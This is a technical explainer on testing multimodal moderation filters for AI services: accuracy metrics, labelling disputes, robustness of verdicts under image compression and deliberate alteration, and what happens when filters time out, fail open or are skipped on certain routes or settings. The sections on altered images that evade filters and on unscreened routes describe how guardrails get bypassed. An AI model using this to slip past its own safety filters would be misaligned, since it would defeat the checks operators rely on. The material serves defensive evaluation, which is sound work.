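Llama Guard 3 Vision's score of 0.0025 on weapons means it caught roughly one weapon in 800, assuming it raised few false alarms. The SingGuard team attributes scores like this to a lack of training on images without text. Differing definitions may also have contributed, since a photograph of a gun breaks some policies and not others. Microsoft, for instance, rates hunting and shooting sport as safe and guns on display as low severity.

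In the paper's table, GPT-5.1 scored 0.878 on hateful memes and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.872, which contradicts the claim in the text that no model scored above 0.87. Every open model scored below 0.87.

A filter with a lower F1 can catch more harmful images. On UnsafeBench's hate category, Qu and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.533 for Q16, a fixed classifier, and 0.423 for OpenAI's GPT-4V. GPT-4V missed fewer of the hateful images than Q16 (14% versus 31%) but wrongly flagged more of the harmless ones (43% versus 17%). A service whose reviewers check every flag might reasonably prefer GPT-4V.

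On a test set with only harmful items, F1 doesn't measure false alarms. For example, on MM-SafetyBench, a set of unsafe requests with pictures, NVIDIA reports an accuracy of 0.56 and an F1 of 0.73 for its Nemotron model. Precision is always 1 because there are no harmless items to flag by mistake, so the F1 of 0.73 means only that the model caught a little over half of the requests.

### When the picture and the words are harmful only together

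A photograph of a rubbish tip and the caption "Our new neighbours have settled in" are each harmless alone, but together they insult the neighbours. If a filter scores the image and the caption separately, lowering the threshold enough to catch either one would also block the photograph in a complaint to the council, or the caption under a picture of a removal van.

A guard model that receives both the image and the text can catch the insult only if it reads the words, recognises the scene and detects how one changes the meaning of the other. Recognising hateful memes often also requires knowledge of stereotypes about a particular group. *KidsNanny* cites research by Qu and colleagues suggesting that models that process both images and text tend to focus on people and objects in the background and overlook words printed on top. KidsNanny's design reads the words reliably but reduces the scene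 to a list of objects, so it would miss a meaning that depends on an expression or a gesture.

*ShieldGemma 2* describes harm that arises from the combination of a picture and the text printed on it as "beyond the scope of our detector". It also excludes conversations that mix several images and messages. An operator who needs to catch such combinations has to add another filter, even if ShieldGemma 2 performs well on photographs.

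Ordinary test sets can hide this weakness, because in many harmful pairs the text or the picture alone reveals the harm. The SingGuard team's benchmark therefore labels each pair by whether the harm lies in the image, the text, both, or only the combination. To test for the last kind, a tester can turn each harmful pair into two harmless ones by replacing the caption in one and the picture in the other. A filter that flags only the original is responding to the combination, whereas flagging all three means it is reacting to the picture or the words alone.

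### Whose definition of harm?

A filter can apply its own rules perfectly and still score badly if the people who labelled the test images followed different ones. This happens in UnsafeBench. Qu and colleagues collected 12,932 real and AI-generated images and kept the 10,146 they could classify, of which 4,048 were unsafe. Their 11 categories come from OpenAI's policy for its image generator, DALL·E, and include spam, deception and political content, which many filters don't try to detect.

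Three of the researchers labelled the images, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Given the final mix of labels, 0.47 implies that two annotators chose the same label for roughly two images in three. Some of the disagreement was over which images to discard, but a difference of one or two percentage points between filters on this set still probably means little.

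Before testing ShieldGemma 2 on UnsafeBench, Google's developers selected 603 images from the sexual, violence and self-harm categories and relabeled them under Google's own policies. So few images still counted as violent or dangerous that the developers compared filters on those two categories by false positive rate instead of F1, adding recall for the dangerous images. LlavaGuard, an earlier guard model, flagged 87% of the images labeled harmless in the violence category under its original policy and 60% under Google's. Many of the extra flags under the original policy were probably correct by LlavaGuard's own rules.

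This relabelling also makes published figures hard to compare. Google reports an F1 of 0.642 for ShieldGemma 2 on sexual images from UnsafeBench, while KidsNanny's developers measured 0.767. They suggest that thresholds, instructions or the choice of images might explain the gap, but don't mention that Google had changed the labels. Even their higher figure is below the 0.786 that a filter would score by flagging every image, because about 65% of their test images are violations.

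Some low scores come from not telling the model what to look for. Qu and colleagues gave GPT-4V the definition of the category they were testing, whereas Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, gave GPT-4o all 11 definitions and had it choose which one applied. Its F1 ranged from 0.273 for health to 0.787 for sexual content. When the researchers also showed it the most similar case on file and the reasoning behind that verdict, its F1 for health rose to 0.743. The model could evidently understand the images well enough, but a short definition hadn't made the category's boundary clear.

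A provider's category names are an equally unreliable guide to what its filter will block. These are some of Microsoft's severity levels for images that a hospital, museum or school might upload.

| Image | Microsoft's level |
|---|---|
| Wounds, scars and surgical treatment | Safe |
| Hunting, shooting sport and toy guns | Safe |
| Death in a historical or funerary setting | Low |
| Nudity in artwork | Low |
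| "Soft nudity in artwork" | Medium |
| Autopsy | Medium |
| Genocide in a historical or educational setting | Medium |

At the medium threshold, a filter working as Microsoft describes would block a history teacher from uploading a photograph of a mass grave. The two entries for artwork overlap, so it's unclear from the definitions alone whether a painted nude would pass.

An operator can deal with these mismatches by having people judge all the test images again under the service's own policy, not just the ones the filter seems to have got wrong. Suppose a benchmark labels 200 images unsafe and the filter catches 150, for a recall of 75%. Reviewers find that the service allows 30 of the 50 missed images, so recall now appears to be 150 out of 170, or 88%. If they also check the 150 caught images, they might find that the service allows 20 of those too. Recall is then 130 out of 150, or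 87%, and the filter has 20 false alarms that reviewers would not have found by checking only the missed images.

### Measuring accuracy before launch

AWS claims in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025) that its safeguards help customers block "up to 88%" of harmful multimodal content. The announcement gives no false positive rate, so very different filters could fit this claim. The table shows what three of them would do with 10,000 uploads, of which 200 are harmful.

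| Invented filter | Harmful uploads blocked | Harmless uploads blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrongly blocks 1% of harmless uploads | 176 | 98 |
| Wrongly blocks 10% | 176 | 980 |
| Blocks 88% of everything at random | 176 | 8,624 |

AWS's filter is certainly better than the last of these, but the 88% figure alone doesn't rule it out. The announcement also doesn't give the test set, the threshold or the results for each of the six categories. "Up to" normally introduces a maximum, so 88% could be the result for the easiest category or the strictest setting.

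An operator can get the missing numbers from a filter-level test on images labelled under its own policy. At least two people should label each image independently, with a third settling disagreements, and the operator should record, and ideally publish, how often they agreed. Images from the service's own users are the most realistic, if the operator has permission to use them. Public benchmarks are convenient, but developers may have trained their filters on them. The test set should include photographs and AI-generated images, because filters can perform differently on each. Stable Diffusion's safety filter, for example, had an F1 of 0.833 on real sexual images in UnsafeBench and 0.727 on generated ones.

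The harmless images should form two groups, ordinary uploads and near-misses. Near-misses are allowed images that resemble violations:

- medical photographs, such as surgery, rashes and breast examinations;
- news and history, such as war reporting and photographs of atrocities;
- art, such as nude paintings and sculptures;
- family photographs, such as breastfeeding or a day at the beach.

KidsNanny's false-alarm rate depended heavily on which harmless images it was tested on. It wrongly flagged about 1% of images from a collection that contains no people, but 33% of the harmless images in UnsafeBench's sexual category, which UnsafeBench's researchers had found by searching for unsafe content. Forms and scanned pages also belong in the test. NVIDIA's Nemotron wrongly flagged 0.1% of educational diagrams and 5.8% of document images, possibly because the documents looked like private records.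 False alarms add up over the pages of a long document, so a rate like 5.8% could get many harmless manuals blocked.

**Trying several thresholds.** The next table gives invented results for one filter.

| Threshold | Violations caught | Ordinary images flagged | Near-misses flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 97% | 6% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 2% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 0.7% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 61% | 0.1% | 5% |

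If near-misses make up a share *n* of harmless uploads, the overall false positive rate is (1 − *n*) times the rate for ordinary images plus *n* times the rate for near-misses. At a threshold of 0.5, a general chat service where *n* is 5% would wrongly flag about 3.5% of harmless uploads, while a service for doctors where *n* is 60% would flag 19%. The doctors' service needs a higher threshold or a different filter, and its developers couldn't have learned this from a single average on somebody else's test set.

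The operator should choose the threshold on one half of the images and report results on the other half. Using the same images for both makes the filter look better than it is, because the threshold is partly fitted to quirks of that set. It also helps to decide in advance how to count answers that aren't verdicts. Qu and colleagues counted a model's refusal to answer as "unsafe", while the SingGuard team counted any output without a clear verdict as wrong.

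Testers should report results for each category, because an average can hide one that the filter hardly detects, as Llama Guard 3 Vision's result on weapons shows. They should also report results for each language, because many images contain text. Singh and colleagues list 12 languages for Nemotron, but NVIDIA's documentation for the model names only nine. NVIDIA produced the non-English training text by machine translation from English, so testers should include captions written by native speakers, with local slang and insults.

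Singh and colleagues warn that their model may block too much material about some communities, partly because its training images came from only a few sources. Testers can check for this with matched harmless photographs, such as couples of different sexes and ethnicities kissing, or people in different religious dress at the same kind of event. They should also confirm that an ordinary pride flag passes, because Microsoft's definition of medium-severity hate lists "Nazi flag, confederate flag, and LGBTQIA+ variations and merchandise". This presumably refers to altered versions of the hateful flags, but the wording is ambiguous. Reliably detecting a difference between false positive rates of 5% and 10% takes about 430 images per group, far more than most published tests include.

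**Allowing for chance.** Every rate in the results needs a confidence interval. A common choice, which works even for rates near 0 or 1, is the Wilson interval. For a measured rate *p* on *n* images, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

A filter that catches 90 of 100 violations has a recall between about 83% and 94%. If it catches 900 of 1,000, the interval narrows to 88% to 92%. These calculations assume that the images are independent, so 50 frames from one video should count as closer to a single image.

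When two filters judge the same images, the tester should count the images that only one of them gets right. Suppose a new filter corrects 20 of the old one's mistakes and makes 8 new ones, a net gain of 12. If the two filters were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so the new filter is probably better. If it instead corrects 60 mistakes and makes 48 new ones, the net gain is also 12, but two equally good filters would produce a gap at least that large about 29% of the time.

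## Whether the verdict survives ordinary changes to an image

A service may receive the same picture as an original photograph, a copy that a messaging app has shrunk and compressed, or a screenshot of that copy. All three show the same thing, so the filter should give them the same verdict. An accuracy test on unaltered images doesn't check this, and labelling a new test set for every version would be slow. Testers can instead compare the filter's verdicts on different versions of the same image.

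### A test that needs no correct answer

Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced it in *Metamorphic Testing* for programs whose answers are hard to check. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route through a network. On a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, swapping the start and the destination must give the same length. If the length changes, the tester knows the program has an error without knowing the right answer.

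An image filter must give the same verdict to two versions of an image that show the same thing. To test this, the tester sends an image, alters it in a way that shouldn't affect the verdict, and sends it again. If the verdicts differ, at least one is wrong, but two matching verdicts could also both be wrong.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) applied the method to image moderation in *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, after several of them had tried it on text filters in *MTTM* (2023). Three annotators examined 5,000 images from social platforms and found 240 harmful ones that someone had altered to get past a filter. The researchers used these to derive 21 rules for altering the lettering, the layout or the whole picture, though several rules rest on a single image. They then took harmful sentences that a service already flagged as text, turned them into altered pictures, and counted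 how many the service passed.

Researchers tested an academic model and five commercial services, from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Each commercial service let through every picture altered in at least one way, but few or none altered in another. The five services caught an average of 97.8% of 150 ordinary harmful images, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed this weakness. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the software dates from March 2023 or earlier. They also concern deliberate evasion with pictures of text, and don't predict how compression affects a photograph.

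Researchers have since extended the method. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied 14 rules to harmful recordings. The highest error rates at five commercial services ranged from 16.7% to 51.1%. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) found that simple changes altered some verdicts at all three commercial image-moderation services tested, at rates that differed widely.

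### Flip rates in two directions

A verdict can change in either direction, and each direction needs its own rate:

flip rate for flagged images = flagged images that lose their flag / all images flagged at first

flip rate for harmless images = harmless images that gain a flag / all harmless images passed at first

Alecci and colleagues use the first formula because the labels in public test sets don't always match a service's policy. If a label is stricter than the policy, the filter correctly passes both the original image and the altered one, but a tester who relied on the label would wrongly conclude that the alteration caused the filter to miss the image. Counting only images that the filter flagged before they were altered separates the filter's stability from its accuracy.

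The count leaves out images the filter missed from the start, which is a drawback. Of the images that Alecci and colleagues sent to all three services, between 1.5% and 8.8% passed without any alteration. A weaker filter can miss a much larger share, as in this invented comparison on 1,000 violating images.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged unaltered | 950 | 600 |
| Lost their flag after the change | 57 | 6 |
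| Flip rate for flagged images | 6% | 1% |
| Still flagged after the change | 893 | 594 |

Filter B is six times as stable as filter A, but it misses 406 of the altered images, while filter A misses 107. The table assumes that altering an image never causes a filter to catch one it had missed, though this does happen. A filter that passes everything or flags everything never changes its verdict, so testers should report the flip rate next to recall and the false positive rate.

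Testers can also run the opposite test, in which a small edit removes the harm and the verdict should change. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) uses such pairs and calls the share that receive different verdicts the "flip rate", so a high flip rate is good here. It separately reports the share in which both verdicts are correct, because a filter that passes the harmful version and flags the harmless one also produces a flip.

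A changed verdict is sometimes a correction. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), adding harmless reference documents to harmful requests changed five guard models' verdicts on an average of 10.9% of the requests. About 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the rest corrected a mistake.

Corrections matter a great deal if the tester takes flagged images straight from live traffic. The invented filter from the beginning flagged 67 uploads, 49 of them harmless. If compression removed the flags from some of those 49, the filter would become more accurate, but its flip rate would rise. So although the method can find inconsistent verdicts without labels, an operator who wants to know how many violations would get past the filter should start with images that reviewers have confirmed as violations.

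### A worked example

Suppose an operator has 1,000 confirmed violations that the filter flags. The tester resizes and recompresses each image as a popular messaging app would, and the filter no longer flags 30 of them. The flip rate is 3%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 2.1% to 4.3%.

The operator also tests 1,000 harmless images that the filter passes, and the filter flags 5 of them (0.5%) in the messaging app's version. Harmless uploads are far more common than violations, so even this low rate affects more images. If the invented filter received a million uploads with a 2% base rate, it would catch 18,000 violations and pass 931,000 harmless images. If the same uploads all arrived in the messaging app's version, it would miss about 540 of those violations and flag about 4,700 of those harmless images.

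The tester should send the unaltered images a second time before attributing the 30 lost flags to the app's changes. Some guard models generate text partly at random, so they can give different verdicts on identical files. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested GuardReasoner-VL repeatedly on the same inputs and found that two runs disagreed on 7.8% of image verdicts and 2.5% of text verdicts. For a filter that inconsistent, a 3% flip rate would be very weak evidence that the app's changes affect verdicts. If 10 of the 1,000 images lose their flag when the tester resends them unaltered, the app's changes account for only about 20 of the 30.

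The tester should also save the scores. A violation that drops from 0.95 to 0.72 keeps its flag at a threshold of 0.7, but a slightly stronger change might remove it. Flips are usually most common near the threshold. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) found this for six text guard models in *Guarding the Meaning*. They reworded texts without changing the meaning, and counted a text as flipped if any of its new versions changed the verdict. A rate defined this way rises with the number of versions. If each of ten versions had an independent 3% chance of flipping, about 26% of the originals would flip at least once. Published flip rates are therefore comparable only if the researchers counted flips the same way.

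### Does the altered picture still show the same thing?

A tester needs to limit how far an image may change, because heavy enough compression turns any photograph into a few coloured blocks, and a filter that passes those blocks hasn't made a mistake. Alecci and colleagues compare each altered image with its original using a structural similarity score, which measures how well patterns of light and dark match at several levels of detail. They exclude any version that scores below a set minimum.

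It is hard to know where to set the minimum. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) based its limits on an experiment in which about 2,000 people saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and decided whether each one showed a car. The researchers scored the visual change in each altered picture from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 and found the score at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. On the main set of photographs, that score ranged from 0.48 for one kind of change to 0.98 for another, so a single limit for every kind would be too strict for some and too loose for others.

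Limits for recognising cars may not suit a moderation filter. A score for the whole picture can stay high when a short caption becomes unreadable, even if only the caption was harmful. Reviewers can catch such cases by judging the altered image without having seen the original, because a caption is easier to read the second time.

In the 2023 study, Wang and colleagues had 20 people rate 210 of their altered pictures from 1 to 5 on whether the content was still harmful (average 4.46) and whether a real user might make such a change (average 4.05). The study didn't report separate ratings for each kind of alteration, and with only ten pictures of each, one kind could have been unreadable without lowering the averages much.

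As with disputed benchmark labels, reviewers should check more than the apparent failures. In the worked example, discarding 6 unreadable images from the 30 flips would lower the rate to 2.4%, but any unreadable images among the other 970 would still be in the total.

### Choosing the changes

*PrivMark* (2026), a study of images altered to protect privacy, recommends starting with the changes that platforms apply by default. An operator can identify these changes from the sizes, formats and compression settings of its own uploads, or by sending a harmless photograph through the apps its users favour and measuring the result. For a service that receives the boiler photograph and its manual, the test images might include messaging-app copies, screenshots, sideways phone pictures and poor scans.

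Each change needs its own test, because a filter can be robust to one but not another. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) shows this for classifiers that detect AI-generated images. GAPL, an existing detector, and CuRe, the paper's own, had similar accuracy on images saved at the highest JPEG quality, 91.3% and 92.8%. At the lowest quality tested, GAPL fell to 74.7% and CuRe only to 90.4%. Halving the size of the images did not lower GAPL's accuracy, so testing only resized or clean images would have missed its weakness to compression.

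To estimate the effect on live traffic, the operator can weight the flip rate for each kind of copy by its share of uploads. Suppose 30% of uploads are messaging-app copies with a flip rate of 3%, 15% are screenshots with a rate of 6%, and the rest are unaltered. The weighted rate is 0.30 × 3% + 0.15 × 6% = 1.8%.

Testers should send the altered files through the service's normal conversion steps, use only images the operator may lawfully hold, and test hash matching separately.

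### Repeating the test and retraining

The operator should repeat the test at every release, because a new version of the filter can be more accurate overall but less stable under one kind of change. According to *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021), testers typically use five to nine rules, and the work grows in proportion to their number. With 1,000 images and eight changes, a release test requires 9,000 verdicts, including those on the originals. Na measured about 10 seconds per verdict for GuardReasoner-VL on one graphics card. At that rate, the test would take 25 hours, compared with 15 minutes at 0.1 seconds per verdict.

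Comparing releases by flip rate alone can be misleading. Suppose the old version flags 900 of 1,000 violations and loses 27 of them after compression, a flip rate of 3%. The new version flags 950 and loses 38, a flip rate of 4%. The new version still catches more of the compressed images, 912 against 873. Its flip rate may have risen only because it catches difficult images that score just above the threshold. The operator can check this by comparing the two versions on the images that both flagged before compression.

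Developers can retrain a model on the altered images it got wrong, since each should have the same label as the original. In 2023, Wang and colleagues retrained the academic model on 1,000 pictures that had fooled it. Across the 20 kinds of alteration in their published comparison, the average error rate fell from 84% to 14%, with no loss of accuracy on the original test set. But they retrained and tested on the same kinds of alteration, so the improvement may not extend to new ones.

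Pinneri and Louizos trained text guard models to give reworded versions of a text similar scores, then tested them on styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk. IBM's Granite Guardian became slightly more stable on texts it had confidently rated unsafe, but its flip rate on texts it had confidently rated safe rose from 19% to 27%. They also found that training towards the average score of all the versions made some models stable "in a trivial sense", because it pushed them to rate more texts as safe.

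An operator should keep at least one kind of change out of training and use it only for testing. All versions of a picture should go into the same set, either training or test, or the filter may be tested on a near-copy of an image it was trained on. If retraining lowers the flip rate, the operator should also check that it hasn't lowered recall on unaltered images.

### How a model-level robustness test differs

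Researchers also alter images to test the main model, but for a different purpose. In a typical model-level robustness test, the altered image is meant to change the model's answer. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) gives the standard form. The tester adds a change *δ* to the original image *x*,

*x*′ = *x* + *δ*, with ‖*δ*‖<sub>*p*</sub> ≤ *ε*,

where ‖*δ*‖<sub>*p*</sub> measures the size of the change and *ε* is the largest size allowed. The tester looks for a change within that limit that alters the answer, so the result describes something close to the worst case. A flip-rate test applies the same few everyday changes to every image, whether or not they cause trouble, and measures how often they do.

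*PrivMark*, a harmless example of the model-level kind, alters a personal photograph so that a model will refuse to answer questions about it. It raised the refusal rate of LLaVA-1.5, an open model, from 2.8% to 72.7%. An input filter should pass both versions of such a photograph, because neither breaks the policy. The filter's flip rate could therefore be zero on the images that changed the model's behaviour most. Conversely, ordinary compression can cause the filter to stop flagging a violent image, while the model still recognises the violence and refuses.

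## What happens when the filter fails, is skipped or changes

Even an accurate, stable filter can fail to classify an upload. The filter is usually a separate service, often run by another company, so it can time out, return an error or run under the wrong settings. Its owner can also replace its model without telling anyone. The operator has to decide in advance what to do with uploads the filter hasn't checked.

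### Fail open or fail closed

When a service can't complete a check, it can either let the request through (failing open) or block it (failing closed). Suppose the hypothetical filter from the beginning receives a million uploads a day and is unavailable for 0.1% of them. Of those 1,000 uploads, 20 violate the policy. Failing open would let through 18 violations that the filter would have caught, while failing closed would block 931 harmless uploads that it would have allowed.

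Failing closed stops about 52 harmless uploads for each violation it prevents, however long the outage lasts. Most operators would accept that ratio for possible child abuse material, but probably not for violent film stills, so it makes sense to set the rule separately for each check. The calculation assumes that people behave normally during an outage. If some users notice that the filter is down and send more violating material, failing open will let through more violations than expected from the usual base rate.

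When the filter fails, a service has options between blocking every request and letting them all through unchecked. It can hold the upload and retry the check, answer the written question without the picture, or fall back on a simpler filter. It can also let the request through and check the upload later, which is too late to stop the answer but can still lead to a report or a ban.

Long documents trigger the failure rule most often. Suppose 1% of image checks exceed the service's time limit. As with false alarms, the boiler request's 41 images have about a one in three chance of at least one timeout, if the delays are independent. Retrying each slow check once would reduce that to about 0.4%. In practice, delays cluster when a filter is overloaded, so retries help less and can make the overload worse.

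### What providers do when a check fails

Azure's content filter fails open. Microsoft says that if the filter is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering". The response has HTTP status 200 and looks normal except for an error object where the filter's results would usually be, with the code `content_filter_error` and the message "The contents are not filtered".

A developer can easily miss a filter outage because Azure still returns status 200. Azure rejects a harmful prompt with status 400, so a program that checks only the status will treat an unchecked prompt as one that passed. Monitoring software that counts failed requests will show a healthy service throughout the outage. Microsoft advises developers to look for an error object in the response, but its only example covers a check of the answer that didn't complete. It isn't clear where the error would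 appear if the check of the prompt didn't complete, so a cautious developer would have the program search the whole response.

An application can protect the reader by withholding any answer that arrives with this error, but by then the model has already processed the upload.

OpenAI's inline moderation returns scores alongside the answer, but an error can replace the scores for the input, the output or both. OpenAI tells developers to check whether they have received scores or an error before reading the result. Its Python sample stops the program if either field contains an error, while its Ruby sample prints whatever comes back. In JavaScript, a missing flag counts as false, so a program that doesn't check for errors could treat one as a pass.

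Model Armor reports separately whether a filter found anything and whether it ran. According to Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult*, the overall outcome is "success" if every filter ran, "partial" if some didn't, and "failure" if none did. The match field uses only two values, "match found" and "no match found". A program that reads only that field cannot recognise an upload that no filter checked.

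Text over the length limit produces a similar ambiguity. Under rules Google Cloud introduced in July 2025, the filter for sensitive data returns "skipped" for any text that is too long. The other filters return "match found" for such text if they find something harmful and "skipped" if they don't. A program that blocks only on "match found" will pass long texts that the filters never finished checking. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from a maker of testing software, treats skipped and partial results as indeterminate rather than clean.

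Google's products respond to a Model Armor failure in opposite ways. The platform where developers build with Gemini models skips the screening and continues processing the request if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. In blocking mode, the platform still reports configuration errors, such as a missing permission or an exhausted quota. An ordinary answer from this platform therefore doesn't prove that Model Armor screened the prompt.

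The workplace assistant Gemini Enterprise fails closed by default when a program leaves out the failure setting, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise*. Under the web console instructions, administrators who want to block interactions during failures switch off a toggle that allows them. The toggle may therefore be on by default, so administrators should check it. Google doesn't count blocked queries as breaches of its uptime guarantee under either setting.

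LiteLLM, the gateway that can pass documents to Model Armor, has a `fail_on_error` setting that reverses the outcome. LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor* lists four cases.

| Attachment | Setting on (default) | Setting off |
|---|---|---|
| Web address or file ID, with no contents in the request | Blocked | Passes unscanned |
| Document over 4 MB | Blocked | Passes unscanned |
| Encoded file that LiteLLM can't decode | Blocked | Passes unscanned |
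| Model Armor returns an error | Blocked | Passes unscanned, but LiteLLM still scans the other attachments |

A developer whose users mostly send links might turn the setting off to stop the constant blocking, but would then lose protection in the other three cases too. LiteLLM has a narrower setting, `skip_unscannable_attachments`, that lets links and file IDs through but still blocks oversized documents and requests that hit a Model Armor error. Neither setting affects pictures, which this integration always passes without scanning.

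### Before the model or beside it

A filter can prevent the model from processing an upload only if it finishes before the model starts. If the two run at the same time, the filter can only withhold the answer. Running the filter first makes the user wait longer. If the filter takes 120 milliseconds and the model takes 600 milliseconds to begin its answer, the user waits 720 milliseconds when they run in sequence and 600 when they run together.

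OpenAI's toolkit for building agents runs input checks at the same time as the model by default. OpenAI warns that the model may already have used paid computing time or run tools by the time a check flags the input. Blocking the answer can't undo what those tools did, such as sending an email. OpenAI recommends running the check first when starting the agent before it finishes would be too costly or risky, and running both together when speed matters more.

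An operator can also run some checks before the main model and others alongside it. Hash matching, which is fast and looks for material that should never reach the model, can run first. A slower guard model can run alongside the main model, as long as no tools are used and the user sees none of the answer until the verdict arrives. The service also needs a rule for when the answer is ready before the verdict. If it releases the answer after a short wait even without a verdict, it fails open whenever the guard model is slow.

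Output filters involve the same choice. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a synchronous mode, which holds back each part of the answer until the guardrail has scanned it. It also describes an asynchronous mode, which sends each part immediately, so the user may read harmful text before the guardrail cuts off the rest.

### An image carried into later turns

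Users often ask several questions about the same picture. For each follow-up question, the application normally has to resend the picture to the model or refer to a stored copy. Some filters check the whole conversation each time, while others check only the newest message.

If the filter checks only the newest message, a single failure can affect the rest of the conversation. Suppose the filter times out on the boiler photograph and the service fails open. If the next message is only text, the filter checks that text and the photograph goes to the model unchecked a second time. Even a correctly blocked picture may reach the model with the next message if the application shows an error but leaves the picture in the conversation's history.

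Gemini Enterprise avoids the second problem by screening documents when users add them and discarding any that violate the policy. Other services can mark each file as passed, blocked or unchecked. They should remove blocked files from the history and check any unchecked file before using it again.

A picture that passed may need another check because a later message can make the combination harmful, for example by asking for insults about the person in a family photograph. To limit computation, the pipeline can keep the individual verdicts and repeat only the check that judges text and pictures together. Checking everything again on every turn would also cover this, but ten questions about the boiler manual would then require 410 image checks instead of 41.

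### Testing for failures

Testers can't switch off Microsoft's or Google's filter, but they can simulate its failure by placing a small program between it and the application to delay replies or return errors. If the filter is built into the provider's model service, as on Azure, the program can return a saved response containing the error object. This tests how the application handles the provider's documented error, but not whether the provider returns it.

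The table lists the main tests for a service that fails closed. If the service fails open, the request should continue, but the log should still record that the check didn't finish.

| Test | What the tester sends | What should happen | What the log should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | A harmless photograph, while the filter's reply arrives too late | The service stops the request and the model receives nothing | "Not checked", the waiting time, and no call to the model |
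| Error | The same photograph, with a server error, a quota error and then an empty reply | The same outcome each time | The error and the number of retries, never "safe" |
| Partial failure | The boiler request, with an error on page 23 only | The service stops the whole request | 40 images checked, one not checked |
| Oversized file | A harmless file just over the filter's limit | The service converts the file to a smaller one or rejects it | The file's size, the limit and the action |
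| Corrupt file | A PDF cut off halfway | The service rejects it before either the filter or the model receives it | A decoding error and no verdict |
| Load | Harmless uploads at a rising rate, with a seeded test file in every hundred | The service queues or rejects uploads, and none of the seeded files gets through | As many completed checks as images and texts in the accepted uploads |
| Route | A seeded test file and a harmless file by every route | The filter catches the first and passes the second | One filter call per file, with the route |

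The corrupt-file test addresses the risk that the filter and the model's software may handle a damaged file differently. If the filter can't open the file but the model's software repairs it, a service that lets files through when the filter fails will pass material that only the model can read. Converting the file once and giving the result to both the filter and the model removes that difference.

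The load test shows why services should queue whole uploads rather than individual checks. At 40 boiler uploads a minute, the service would need 1,680 Model Armor requests, 480 more than Google's default quota allows. If Google refused 480 requests at random and the service used a fail-open rule, nearly every upload would have at least one unchecked part, even though most of the individual checks had succeeded.

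Testing each route to a model can uncover faults that would not appear in an outage log. Klymok (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, reported that a content filter attached to a model never triggered when an agent used the model. A Microsoft moderator replied that the filter worked in the console's test pane but that the agent route might not be enforcing it. This is one customer's case, and the moderator did not confirm the cause, but testing only through the pane would have missed the problem.

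Some inputs bypass screening by design. Gemini Enterprise screens its own assistant and the agents that employees build inside the app, but not an organisation's custom agents, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise*. That page also lists images as supported, including those inside documents, whereas Google's general overview of Model Armor lists only text and documents for this product. Sending a test image by itself and then inside a PDF would show which page is right. In OpenAI's agent toolkit, an agent's input checks run only if that agent is the first in the workflow. The gateway agentgateway doesn't call Model Armor when a request contains none of the types of text the operator has chosen to check.

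Settings can have the same effect as an outage. If an administrator turns on Model Armor for a whole project with Google's command, it starts in a mode that inspects prompts without blocking them. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* describes a "Disable" option that removes any detection rules the project has inherited. A developer can also attach a template, a saved set of filter settings, to a single request. For that request, the template replaces the project's settings, and Google's platform ignores its own safety filters. Running the route tests after every settings change would catch these mistakes.

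For any of these tests, the log has to distinguish a clean verdict from no verdict. LiteLLM's observation mode, which scans requests without blocking them, records each result as `success`, `guardrail_flagged` or `guardrail_failed_to_respond`. A Gemini Enterprise administrator can turn on audit logs that record each call to screen a prompt, but not the prompt. Comparing the number of those calls with the number of prompts the assistant received would show whether any went unscreened.

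### Seeded test files

The tests above show how the service behaves on the day someone runs them. Operators can also check the filter during ordinary operation with a seeded test file, a harmless file that they have set the filter to catch, such as a picture on a private hash list or a document containing a made-up forbidden word. Their software uploads the file at regular intervals and raises an alarm if it gets through.

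Google suggests that developers test Model Armor when they first set it up for Gemini models, by sending a prompt designed to violate the policy and checking that the reply lists Model Armor as the reason for the block. Repeating this test every few minutes would monitor the filter continuously.

For the alarm to be reliable, each check needs its own test file and a similar file that should pass, as in the coverage tests. The software should also change the test file slightly each time, for instance by printing the time in a corner. Some pipelines store verdicts and reuse them for identical files, so they could keep blocking an unchanged file even while the filter was down. Test accounts and labels keep these uploads out of abuse statistics and real reports.

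If the filter is completely down, a file sent every five minutes reveals it within five minutes. Partial failures take longer to find. If a share *s* of uploads skips the filter at random, the chance that at least one of *n* seeded files gets through is

1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *s* is 5%, the operator must send 59 files to have a 95% chance of detecting the problem, which takes nearly five hours at that rate. If the cause is one faulty server out of 20, the operator would find it in a single round by sending a file to each server.

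### When the filter changes version

OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that policies based on particular scores may need recalibration. The sample code requests the "latest" version, so an upgrade could change an application's verdicts without any change by its developer.

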